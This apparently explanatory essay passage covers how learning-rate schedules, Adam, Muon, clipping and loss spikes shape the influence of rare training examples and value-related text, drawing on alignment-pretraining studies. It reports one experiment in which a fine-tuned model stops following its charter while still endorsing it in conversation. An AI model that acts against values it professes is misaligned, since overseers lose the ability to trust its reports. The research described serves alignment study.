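| 1 | Warm-up | 0.1 | 2.6% |
| 2 | Peak | 0.4 | 17.3% |
| 3 | Peak | 0.4 | 28.8% |
| 4 | Decay | 0.2 | 18.0% |
| 5 | Decay | 0.1 | 10.0% |

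The starting parameters make up the other 23.3 per cent. The same example would count 11 times as much at step 3 as at step 1. The first and last steps have the same learning rate, but the last counts nearly four times as much because no later step shrinks its contribution.

An early step has less influence than its share suggests, because its update becomes less relevant as the rest of the network changes. Bergsma and colleagues measured how well finished models predicted the batches they had trained on. The models retained early batches less well than the formula suggested, and adding a factor for how far training had progressed improved the formula's predictions.

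They then trained ten copies of a 610-million-parameter model, giving each the same code-rich data in a different tenth of training. In one test, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70 per cent of the steps. The copy that received that data just before the drop had the lowest final loss on code. Placing the data later, when the ordinary training loss was falling quickly, led to a higher final loss on code.

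The schedule can also give the last examples too much weight. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that language models fitted the end of their training data too closely when the learning rate stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak, but not when it fell to zero. A falling rate offsets the extra influence examples have from coming last, as it does for the learner that averages its outcomes.

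### Good data at a low learning rate

Developers often save their best text for midtraining, a stage at the end of pretraining, so that the model won't forget it. But the learning rate is usually lowest then. Luo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted from lowest to highest quality. The sorted order gave a clearly lower loss when the learning rate was constant, but most of that advantage disappeared with the usual decay, and stronger decay left less of it. Their best recipe lowered the rate only moderately and averaged the last few saved copies of the model to reduce noise. It raised average benchmark scores by 1.64 per cent over random order with standard decay.

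*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes more than 250 training runs on the same problem. In one set, a model that had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text received another 21 billion, always with a tenth of them mathematical. When the learning rate fell throughout this period, introducing the mathematics early and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end, but when the rate stayed constant, saving it for the end was better.

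The best results came from keeping the learning rate high after the special text was introduced and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 series of runs, the best decay lasted for 10 to 40 per cent of the period in which the model received special text. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found a similar interaction in a smaller comparison. Adding more curated text in the last tenth of training gave the best benchmark score under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, but slightly lowered the score under cosine decay. The report's tentative explanation is that cosine decay left the learning rate too low for the model to adapt to the new text.

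These studies measured loss and benchmark scores, not values. If the learning rate affects training on value-related text in the same way, a developer who saves that text for the end of training could unintentionally weaken its effect.

### Early experiences and later stages

The order of examples can also matter in ways that the size of each step doesn't capture. Alessandro Achille and colleagues found that image networks have critical learning periods, a term borrowed from animal development. Networks that trained on blurred pictures for too long at the start never fully recovered, even after long training on sharp ones. In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described a primacy bias in reinforcement learning. Agents that trained too heavily on their first experiences learned poorly from later ones, and periodically resetting part of the network helped.

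Both effects concern skills. A network can forget the details of its first examples and still keep the general features it built from them, so these effects need not contradict the finding that language models retain early batches poorly.

The learning rate in later stages also affects how much of the early learning survives. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each on conversations with an assistant. They compared runs at points where the models fitted the conversations equally well, and found that models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities.

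This happens because a larger step changes the model's internal features in proportion to its size, but lowers the loss by less than that proportion. For example, if a step of size s lowers the loss by s − s²/2, a step of 0.2 lowers it by 0.18 and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. The larger step changes the features five times as much but lowers the loss less than three times as much.

The study also addresses catastrophic overtraining, in which longer pretraining makes a model better before fine-tuning but worse after it. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to the decay of the learning rate during pretraining. At a lower rate, the model settles in a region where the loss curves more sharply, so the same fine-tuning steps disturb the model more. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters whose rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, sharpness and forgetting both rose suddenly when the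 decay began. Rofin and colleagues accept that this evidence is partly correlational.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* supports the same conclusion. Models with 1 and 8 billion parameters performed better after fine-tuning when their learning rate had not decayed during pretraining. Both studies measured capabilities, but if values behave similarly, the decay that protects a model from noise in its last pretraining data may also make its earlier values easier to overwrite.

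### Weighting values on purpose

Several recent experiments varied the amount of value-related text in pretraining, then measured what remained after post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. They trained one model on unfiltered text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more models received the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

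The models then chose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of short scenarios. The first column gives results for scenarios like those in the synthetic documents, and the second for scenarios from other sources.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, similar scenarios | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
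| Plus 1% about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Plus 1% about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1 per cent of good examples had a larger effect than removing the 9 per cent of pretraining documents that the filter had flagged. The models differed in how often they saw a kind of text, not in the learning rate for each document, but extra copies and extra weight have roughly the same average effect. The added text probably had such a large effect because it closely matched the test, describing how an AI behaves in this kind of dilemma.

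All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. The model trained on bad examples also became less harmful than the unfiltered one, so the effect of the bad examples had reversed. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly. They trained each model only once and did not test reinforcement learning.

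Timing made little difference in this experiment. After post-training, models that had seen good examples throughout chose the harmful action 13.2 per cent of the time. Models that had seen them only in an extra final stage, which made up about 1 per cent of training and used roughly a tenth as much synthetic text, did so 15.2 per cent of the time.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion. They inserted short first-person reflections expressing a set of values into about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents, which added only 0.55 per cent to the training text. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the reflections from the start, and another was trained on them only in midtraining. After identical post-training, the model with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest in a set of moral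 dilemmas, while the model with late reflections ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models trained without any reflections. The model with early reflections also chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones in helping the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Minder and colleagues added the late reflections during the final cooldown, when the rate was falling, whereas Tice and colleagues raised the rate again at the start of midtraining. The studies also used different texts and tests, so only an experiment that varied timing and learning rate separately could show how much the learning rate contributed. Until then, the advantage of early reflections is not clear evidence of a critical period for values.

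To test whether the values survived further training, Minder and colleagues also trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, which weakened the values of all of them. The models with early reflections still held the values more strongly than the others, and mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored most of what the other models had lost as well. Much of the benefit of the early reflections disappeared when post-training used ordinary data instead of data written in a matching style.

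In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues found that much smaller amounts of later data can override such text. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and midtrained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow a fair-allocation charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. In new cases where the required crew was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. This fell to 13 per cent when the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter.

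The 164 examples clearly dominated, but this doesn't require an unusual learning rate or example weight. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so the 164 were the only fine-tuning examples that distinguished between them. A model that predicted charter-following behavior would also have had larger errors on these examples, so they would have changed its weights more. The altered model described and endorsed the charter in conversation as readily as before, so a test that only asked about its values would have missed the change.

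The result contrasts with earlier findings by Ji and colleagues. As *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises them, further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is much more robust. Midtraining comes between the two, and the model had not seen the charter before then, so it may have learned the charter less firmly than values that appear throughout pretraining.

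The type of post-training also matters. In another model, midtraining on the charter raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task, without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues used a single training run for most conditions. They also cite conflicting results from AI companies. Researchers at Anthropic found that the effects of training on documents about its constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have, could persist through reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when they trained models to reason.

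## Adaptive optimizers and rare experiences

A learning-rate schedule changes the step size for every parameter at once, whereas Adam also sets a separate step size for each parameter. These separate step sizes implicitly weight the training examples, because an experience has more effect if it acts on parameters that take large steps. Developers choose an optimizer for speed and stability, but their choice also affects this weighting.

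### How Adam sets each step

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced the algorithm for large models whose gradients are noisy or mostly zero. For a single parameter with gradient g and learning rate η, the update is:

m = β1 × old m + (1 − β1) × g

v = β2 × old v + (1 − β2) × g²

new parameter = old parameter − η × m / (√v + ε)

The running average of gradients, m, is called momentum and smooths out differences between batches. The second-moment estimate, v, is a running average of squared gradients, so √v reflects the gradients' typical size regardless of sign. The constants β1 and β2 set how far back the averages reach, roughly 1/(1 − β) steps, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so Adam also divides m by 1 − β1^t and v by 1 − β2^t at step t to keep them from being too small early on.

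After these corrections, m equals g and v equals g² on the first step, so the parameter moves by η whether the gradient is 0.001 or 1,000. Multiplying all of a parameter's gradients by 100 also leaves its updates unchanged, because m and √v both grow a hundredfold.

The usual advice is to set β1 to 0.9 and β2 to 0.999. This β2 makes v an average over about 1,000 steps, but large language models are often trained with a shorter average. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) lists the published settings of GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, which all used a β2 of 0.95, or about 20 steps. Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

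### Less learning after large gradients

Suppose a parameter's gradients have been 1 for a long time, and one batch then produces a gradient of 10. With β2 at 0.95 and no momentum, Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, jumps from 1 to 5.95. SGD would take a step ten times the usual size, but Adam's step is only 10/√5.95, or 4.1, times the usual size. If the next gradient is 1 again, Adam moves the parameter only 0.42 times as far as usual. With β2 at 0.999, v hardly changes, and the two steps are 9.5 and 0.95 times the usual size. Under the hybrid Pearce-Hall rule, a surprise instead raises the learning rate for the next event.

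Like the Kalman filter, Adam takes smaller steps when gradients are noisy. If a parameter's gradients average 1 and their noise has a standard deviation of 3, then v, the running average of squared gradients, is about 1 + 9 = 10, and the average step is 0.32 times what it would be without noise. But v also rises when gradients grow because the best value of the parameter has moved. The Kalman rate should then go up, but Adam's goes down. If the gradients rise from 1 to 10 and stay there, Adam soon returns to its old pace of η per step, while SGD moves ten times as fast as before.

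The comparison also shows how much an ideal learner would help rare experiences. For a quantity that never changes, the Kalman rate is inversely proportional to the number of observations. Statisticians often use the squared gradient as a rough measure of how much a batch reveals about a parameter, which suggests a rate inversely proportional to the sum of the squared gradients. A parameter with a thousandth of the evidence would then have a thousand times the rate. Adam divides by the square root instead, so its adjustment is much weaker. In 2020, Laurence Aitchison showed that a Bayesian filter can also produce the square root if it accounts for the other parameters changing during training.

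### Rare experiences with parameters of their own

A language model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. If a batch doesn't contain a token, that token's input embedding gets no gradient, so the input embedding of a rare name may go many steps without one.

Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 1 at every step and another has a gradient of 1 once in 1,000 steps. The table shows how far each moves in 1,000 steps, as a multiple of the learning rate. For Adam, β1 is 0.9.

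| Optimizer | Constantly used parameter | Rarely used parameter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1,000 | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| Adam, β2 = 0.95 | 1,000 | 5.8 | about 1/170 |
| Adam, β2 = 0.999 | 1,000 | 25 | about 1/40 |

If v averaged over a much longer period, it would be about 1/1,000 for the rare parameter. Its square root would be about 1/32, so the parameter would move 32 times the learning rate, or roughly 1/30 as far as the constantly used one. The shorter averages boost the rare parameter less, because v is at its highest when the gradient arrives. A rare token still gains about 6-fold over SGD with GPT-3's settings, and about 25-fold with a β2 of 0.999.

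In this example, Adam narrows the gap that SGD leaves between the rare and common experiences, but the common one still moves its parameter much further. The improvement also depends on the rare experience having parameters that other experiences don't update. Adam receives only the averaged gradient of each batch, which doesn't show which example each contribution came from, so it can't favour an example for being rare.

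### Rare experiences that share a parameter

Adam can favour common experiences over rare ones when the two act on the same parameter in opposite directions. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) started from reports that Adam sometimes failed when a few rare batches had large and informative gradients. They reduced the problem to a single parameter, x, kept between −1 and 1. The gradient is C, a number greater than 2, at one step in three, and −1 at the other two. Over the three steps the gradients add up to C − 2, which is positive, so the best value of x is −1.

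They set β1 to 0 and β2 to 1/(1 + C²). If C is 3, then β2 is 0.1, and each round of three steps soon settles into the same pattern:

| Gradient | √v | Movement of x, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 |

The net movement is +0.68, so x ends up at +1, the worst possible value. SGD would move by −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 in each round and reach the correct end. Adam moves the wrong way because the large gradient raises v before its own step is taken, which shrinks that step, and v has mostly decayed by the time the small gradients arrive.

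No developer would set β2 to 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues proved that a similar counterexample exists for any fixed β1 and β2 with β1 below √β2, a condition the usual settings meet. In this version, the gradient is C once every C steps and −1 on all the others. With C = 100 and the GPT-3 settings, the large gradient moves x by about 5.8 learning rates in the right direction, while the 99 small ones together move it by about 19.5 in the wrong direction.

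The table also shows 5.8 for the rarely used parameter, where the gradient was 1 instead of 100. After a long quiet period, nearly all of v comes from the new gradient, so the gradient's size cancels out of the update. Under Adam, a rare event can therefore move a parameter by a roughly fixed amount, however strong its gradient. That amount is ample if nothing opposes the event, but too small if many small gradients do.

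Researchers have since debated how much the counterexample matters. Heilman and Mohanty extended it to every choice of β1 and β2, using gradients no larger than 3, and to AdamW and several other optimizers. Adam also fails when each step draws its gradient at random rather than in a regular order. But their proof requires C to be only slightly above 2. Their formulas imply that, with the GPT-3 settings, Adam fails on the three-step example only if C is between 2 and about 2.003, where the large gradient and the small ones almost cancel and the wrong answer increases the loss only slightly.

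Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, point out that Reddi and colleagues fixed Adam's settings first and then constructed a problem on which Adam fails with those settings. Developers start with the problem and then choose the settings. For a given problem, unmodified Adam converges if β2 is close enough to 1. This is reassuring for someone who can tune β2 to the rarest experience that matters, but a β2 of 0.95 averages over only about 20 steps, and many experiences come up less often than that.

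Reddi and colleagues also proposed a remedy, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far. This keeps the steps from small gradients from growing after the large gradient has passed. AMSGrad has better convergence guarantees, but Adam is still more widely used.

### Sign descent and rare words

If β1 and β2 are both zero, Adam moves every parameter by η in the direction that lowers the loss, whatever the size of the gradient. Researchers call this sign descent and often study it in place of Adam because it is easier to analyse.

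Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, showed why plain gradient descent learns rare words slowly. They started with a small transformer and removed parts until only one score per token was left. This minimal model learns how common each token is and ignores context. Sign descent kept its advantage over plain gradient descent at every stage, which suggests that the advantage comes from word frequencies and not from the transformer architecture.

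In the minimal model, the gradient of a token's score is the probability the model gives the token minus its true frequency. Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.001 each, but their true frequencies are 0.1 and 0.0001. The gradients are −0.099 and 0.0009, so plain gradient descent changes the common token's score 110 times as fast, while sign descent changes both at the same speed. Yadav and colleagues proved that the number of steps gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, while the number sign descent needs grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of vocabulary size, which is about 117 for a vocabulary of 50,000.

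The proof covers sign descent with exact gradients. With small batches, noise adds terms to the guarantee that can hide the advantage. Yadav and colleagues say nobody has yet given a theoretical explanation for Adam's advantage in this model.

### Muon and rare patterns

Muon, an optimizer from 2024, evens out steps differently. Most of a network's parameters are arranged in tables called matrices, and a matrix of gradients can be split into separate patterns, each with its own strength. Muon keeps the patterns but gives them all roughly the same strength. If a common pattern has a strength of 10 and a rare one has a strength of 0.1, SGD moves 100 times as far along the common one, while Muon moves about equally far along both.

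The two patterns can involve the same parameters, so a rare experience needs only a distinct pattern, not its own parameters, to gain under Muon. In 2025, Shuche Wang and colleagues reported that Muon does better than Adam at "tail-end associative memory learning", which means storing associations that are rare in the training data, such as obscure facts. But Muon doesn't help when a rare experience pushes the parameters in exactly the opposite direction to common ones, and Heilman and Mohanty proved that their counterexample applies to Muon too.

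### How soon training reaches a minority

Rare words are easy to identify, but a data set can also contain small groups that nobody has labelled. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, studied how soon different optimizers start to reduce the loss on such groups. They split the total loss into majority and minority parts, and assumed only a limit, ψ, on how strongly the minority can influence training. Roughly, ψ is the minority's share of the data multiplied by how sharply its gradients change.

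Early in training, the majority's pull is so strong that every step helps the majority, no matter which small group is the minority. This phase ends when a step could help some possible minority at the majority's expense, and the time taken to reach that point is called the entry time. Lezane and colleagues proved upper limits on the entry time that grow with 1/ψ² for gradient descent and with 1/ψ for idealized versions of Adam and Muon, where ψ measures the strength of the minority's pull. If that pull is ten times weaker, the limit is 100 times larger for gradient descent and ten times larger for the other two.

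A higher upper limit on entry time doesn't prove that entry takes longer, so the researchers also measured entry times in simple regression problems. When the minority's pull fell to a tenth, the ratio of gradient descent's entry time to sign descent's rose about eightfold on superconductor data and a little over twofold on data about song release years. The theoretical limits suggest a tenfold rise, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Entry also marks only the end of the phase in which the majority always gains, and the model may not have learned anything about the real minority by then.

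In larger networks the researchers couldn't measure entry times, so they compared accuracy. In one task, a network distinguished lodgepole pine forests from all others, and the hidden minority was aspen forest, 1.6 per cent of the data. In the other, a network classified pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, after the researchers had removed most of the cars. The table gives average accuracy during training, with the minority first.

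| Task | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest type | 51.4% / 88.3% | 63.9% / 91.0% | not given |
| Pictures | 86.0% / 92.9% | 91.8% / 95.5% | 96.5% / 98.4% |

In both tasks, AdamW's advantage over SGD was larger for the minority group. In the picture task this was temporary, because both groups reached 99 per cent accuracy soon after the averaging period. AdamW was run with β1 and β2 set to zero, so these results concern sign descent rather than AdamW with its usual settings.

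One experiment compared SGD, ordinary AdamW and Muon for training a small language model on Wikipedia articles. With SGD, the loss on the rarest 5 per cent of tokens rose throughout the 2,000 steps, while the loss on other tokens fell. With AdamW and Muon, the loss on rare tokens rose at first and then fell. By the end, the Muon model predicted rare tokens better than a fully trained reference model did, but its predictions of common tokens suffered somewhat. An optimizer can therefore shift a model's priorities towards rare experiences as well as away from them, at least for a time.

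### A delay that persists under AdamW

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gives a less favourable picture of AdamW. It measured how long a network took to reach 90 per cent training accuracy overall, and how much longer it took to reach 90 per cent on the minority. The catch-up cost is that extra time as a percentage of the time taken to reach 90 per cent overall.

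ResNet18, a common image network, needed 292 per cent more training time to learn one of ten picture classes when that class had 1 per cent of its usual images. The extra time fell to 164 per cent at a tenth of the usual number and to zero at 80 per cent. In a census data set where the minority was women with high incomes, about 3 per cent of the people, the extra time was 416 per cent. A developer who stopped that run as soon as overall accuracy looked good would have completed less than a fifth of the training the minority needed. Larger networks needed less extra time, but ResNet101, the largest, still needed 145 per cent more at the strongest imbalance.

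Bachoc and colleagues explain the delay by comparing the solution for all the data with the solution for the majority alone, which are very close together when the minority is small. Suppose the majority's loss is x²/2 and the minority's is 0.01 × (x − 1)²/2. The majority's loss is lowest at x = 0, and the combined loss is lowest at x = 0.0099. Training goes most of the way towards both points at once. A model that has taken account of the minority differs from one that has ignored it only by the short distance between these points, where the gradients are tiny.

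In preliminary tests with AdamW, the minority needed a comparable percentage of extra training, which is compatible with the results of Lezane and colleagues. If AdamW halves the time to both points, the minority does better at any given step, but the ratio between the two times stays the same. The stopping point then matters more for dominance than the optimizer does, much as it did when the weights on examples faded.

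### Shortcuts and the examples that expose them

Rare examples are especially important when only they distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave networks data in which a simple feature nearly always predicted the right answer and a more complex feature always did. Networks trained with SGD tend to rely on the simple feature. Adam evens out the steps across parameters, so the parameters for the complex feature can grow even while the simple one produces larger gradients. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that, for a small network and artificial data, gradient descent learns a rule that uses only the simple feature, while sign descent learns one that uses both.

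In one experiment, pictures of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner, and pictures of 1 and 2 had a green one. When the researchers swapped the colours and tested again, the network trained with SGD got 66.6 per cent right and the one trained with Adam got 86 per cent right.

In a harder test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck. The photograph always determined the right answer, and the digit agreed with it 95 per cent of the time. In the worst group, where the two disagreed, accuracy was 0.8 per cent with SGD and 14.2 per cent with Adam. Both figures are very low, so Adam hardly changed what these networks did, but it had more effect on what they represented. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71.0 per cent for SGD and 84.7 per cent for Adam.

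Adam also did better on the worst-performing group in four standard benchmarks. In one of them, models judge whether online comments are toxic and may wrongly rely on mentions of race or religion. Such reliance is close to a learned value, because a model that treats any mention of a group as toxic will do so in many settings.

The 164 examples that decided between two motives in the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues played a similar role. If the findings about shortcuts apply here, the choice of optimizer could affect how strongly a model responds to such examples. They may not apply, because the 164 examples already had a large effect in that experiment, and it isn't obvious which of the two motives is simpler for a language model.

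### Small batches close most of the gap

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that SGD can still learn rare things well in a language model if the batches are small. They trained models with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, with carefully tuned learning rates and momentum. With 64 sequences in each batch, SGD did about as well as Adam, but with 1,024 it did much worse. In a run with a billion parameters and only 16 sequences per batch, SGD ended slightly ahead of Adam.

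They also sorted tokens into ten groups by frequency. With large batches, SGD lagged behind Adam on every group, most of all on the rarest tokens. With small batches, the extra lag on rare tokens disappeared, even though token frequencies were just as unequal. Rarity alone therefore can't explain the extra lag.

Srećković and colleagues suggest an explanation based on noise. Suppose a parameter's true gradient is a tenth as large as the noise from a single example. With one example per batch, sign descent moves in the right direction 54 per cent of the time, so most steps cancel out and the average progress per step is 8 per cent of the learning rate. With 100 examples per batch, there is less noise, so the direction is right 84 per cent of the time and the average progress rises to 68 per cent. SGD's average progress per step is the same at both batch sizes. Larger batches mean fewer steps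 on a fixed amount of data, and sign descent, unlike SGD, partly compensates by making more average progress per step.

Another of their experiments shows that how a step is divided among the parameters matters more than its total length. With large batches, they combined the direction of Adam's step with the length of SGD's, and the model learned about as well as with Adam. When they combined SGD's direction with Adam's length, it learned about as well as with SGD.

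Developers of large models train with large batches to use many chips efficiently, so the difference between the optimizers still matters to them. How much a rare experience affects the model depends on the batch size as well as the optimizer. A developer who increases the batch size to finish training sooner may therefore change how well the model learns rare material, even if the data stays the same.

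### Gradient clipping

Many developers also limit how much any single batch can change the model. Gradient clipping measures the length of the whole gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and shrinks the gradient if it is longer than a threshold τ:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, τ / length)

GPT-3 and Llama 2 were trained with gradients clipped to a maximum length of 1. If a batch's gradient has a length of 5, clipping divides it by 5, so every example in the batch gets a fifth of its normal weight, including ordinary examples that share the batch with an unusual one.

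Clipping is often necessary. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD with large batches diverged without it, though it made no difference to the results with small batches. But clipping can greatly reduce the influence of rare experiences. For the parameter with a gradient of 100 once every 100 steps and −1 at the other 99, SGD without clipping moves it the right way, by 100 − 99 = 1 times the learning rate every 100 steps. With a threshold of 10, the large gradient contributes only 10 and the small ones still contribute 99, so the parameter moves the wrong way. Clipping has the same effect here as the Huber loss, which caps the error from a rare win.

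With Adam, clipping makes the result worse. Reducing the large gradient to 10 also keeps v small, so the small gradients produce nearly full steps. Under the GPT-3 settings with clipping, the large gradient moves the parameter by about 5 times the learning rate and the small ones move it by about 78 times, compared with 5.8 and 19.5 without clipping. If the rare experience has its own parameters, clipping hardly matters under Adam, because dividing all of a parameter's gradients by the same number leaves its steps unchanged.

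The theory of Lezane and colleagues also allows for this drawback. Clipping never lowers their upper limit on the entry time, and it raises the limit when the threshold is low compared with the minority's pull. Neither they nor Srećković and colleagues measured how clipping affects accuracy on a minority, so the harm could be small if rare examples seldom push a batch over the threshold.

### From rare words to learned values

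These experiments concern rare words, image classes, census groups and shortcuts, and none measured whether a different optimizer gives a language model different values. The nearest general evidence is in a 2025 paper by Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* argues that the optimizer affects which solution a network reaches as well as how fast it gets there. In one of the paper's examples, small networks learned to recognise handwritten digits two classes at a time. Networks trained with Adam forgot the earlier digits much more than networks trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that also accounts for how parameters affect one another, and lowering Adam's learning rate didn't reduce the forgetting.

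If values behave in the same way, the effect of an adaptive optimizer should depend on how a rare experience relates to common ones. Documents about a named charter or an invented AI system use distinctive words, so part of what they teach goes into parameters that little else affects, and Adam gives those parameters larger steps. Suppose instead that most examples teach a model to do what the user asks, and a few teach it an exception, which is to refuse when the request would harm someone else. The refusals use mostly the same words and parameters as the ordinary answers, and they push some of those parameters in the opposite direction, as the rare gradient does in the counterexample of Reddi and colleagues.

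This would be a distortion in the sense of the argument's third premise, because an example's weight would depend on its vocabulary and the batch size instead of its importance to the developer. However, this is an inference from very simple models. A network with billions of parameters can often represent an exception separately from the rule, and fine-tuning usually mixes examples in large batches, so few exceptions appear alone after a long gap.

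Researchers could test the idea by repeating the charter experiment with SGD, AdamW and Muon, on the same data and with several batch sizes. They would need to compare the models at equal training loss, since an optimizer that learned everything faster would otherwise seem to favour the rare examples. They could also vary whether the 164 deciding examples use the same words as the rest. This would separate the advantage of having distinct parameters from the disadvantage of opposing a common habit.

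## Loss spikes: causes and lasting effects

In a loss spike, the training loss rises sharply within a few steps, along with the gradients, and then usually falls back. A single example could dominate what the model learned if it caused a spike and later training never undid the resulting update. But the example seen at the start of a spike may be an ordinary one that came up when training was already unstable, and the model may recover completely. Nearly all the experiments on spikes measured loss or accuracy rather than learned values.

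### The same data with and without a spike

The best-known case is PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google trained in 2022. Its developers, Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues, reported that its loss spiked roughly 20 times. Each time, they restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data around it.

To test whether the skipped data were at fault, Google's researchers trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, and the loss did not spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) concludes that bad examples alone can't explain spikes.

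Chen and colleagues also provoked spikes in smaller models by setting the learning rate unusually high. Skipping every batch with an extreme loss and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only delayed the next spike. Leaving out the 0.2 per cent of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well overall.

At the peak of one spike, the highest loss came from the word "Commandery". Given "Command", the model had to predict "ery" but gave nearly all the probability to "ible", for a loss of 610. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability would have had a loss of only 10.8. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. The text was harmless, so the extreme loss must have come mostly from the state of the model.

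Much larger runs provide similar evidence. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes training six language models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. In the largest run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team repeatedly restarted from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within a few steps. When the team restarted from step 196,000 instead, training passed the same point without a spike. If the data came in the same order each time, something in the batches near that point may have triggered the spikes, but only in a model that was already vulnerable.

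Two of the smaller models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same batches at every step, yet the first had 509 spikes and the second 105. Another such pair had 226 and 33. The counts would probably be closer if particular batches caused most of the spikes, although the models differ in size and design, so some may be more sensitive than others.

Some spikes have a clear cause in the data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of training to text with almost no variety, such as one token repeated throughout the context. Duplicated samples also produced regular sharp dips in the loss. A brief change in the loss may therefore reflect only an unusually hard or easy batch. By contrast, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) could not trace the spikes in its chemistry model to any particular example.

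### How Adam's memory produces a spike

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, showed that Adam can produce a spike even when the data never change. Their simplest case has a single parameter, θ, and a loss of ½θ², so the gradient is θ and the loss is lowest at zero. Adam multiplies its running average of gradients, m, by an effective step size, which is the learning rate divided by √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients. A spike then develops in five stages:

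1. The loss falls steadily, and the gradients shrink.
2. The second-moment estimate, v, decays as well, so the effective step size grows although the learning rate is constant.
3. The effective step size passes the limit of stability. Each step now overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started, so the gradients begin to grow. They are still small compared with √v, so v keeps falling and the steps keep growing. The loss jumps.
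4. The gradients become large enough to raise v, which reduces the effective step size.
5. Once the effective step size is below the limit again, the loss falls.

Without momentum, one step with effective step size s takes θ to (1 − s) × θ. The limit is s = 2, where θ changes sign but keeps its size. When s is 2.2, the size of θ grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, so the loss grows by a factor of 1.44 per step, or about 1,500-fold in 20 steps.

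Momentum raises the limit because successive gradients with opposite signs partly cancel. Exactly at the limit, θ and m both change sign at every step but keep their size. The previous value of m was therefore −m. With β1 at 0.9:

m = 0.9 × (−m) + 0.1 × θ

This gives m = θ/19. To take θ to −θ, the step s × m has to equal 2θ, so s is 2 × 19 = 38. Bai and colleagues tried a range of learning rates, and the spike always began when the ratio of the learning rate to √v reached about 38.

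In one run with β2 at 0.99, the instability began at step 782, but v kept decaying until step 845. Since √v fell by about 0.5 per cent per step, the effective step size grew by another 37 per cent over those 63 steps. With β1 at 0.6 and β2 at 0.5, v responded immediately to the growing gradients, and the loss oscillated slightly instead of spiking.

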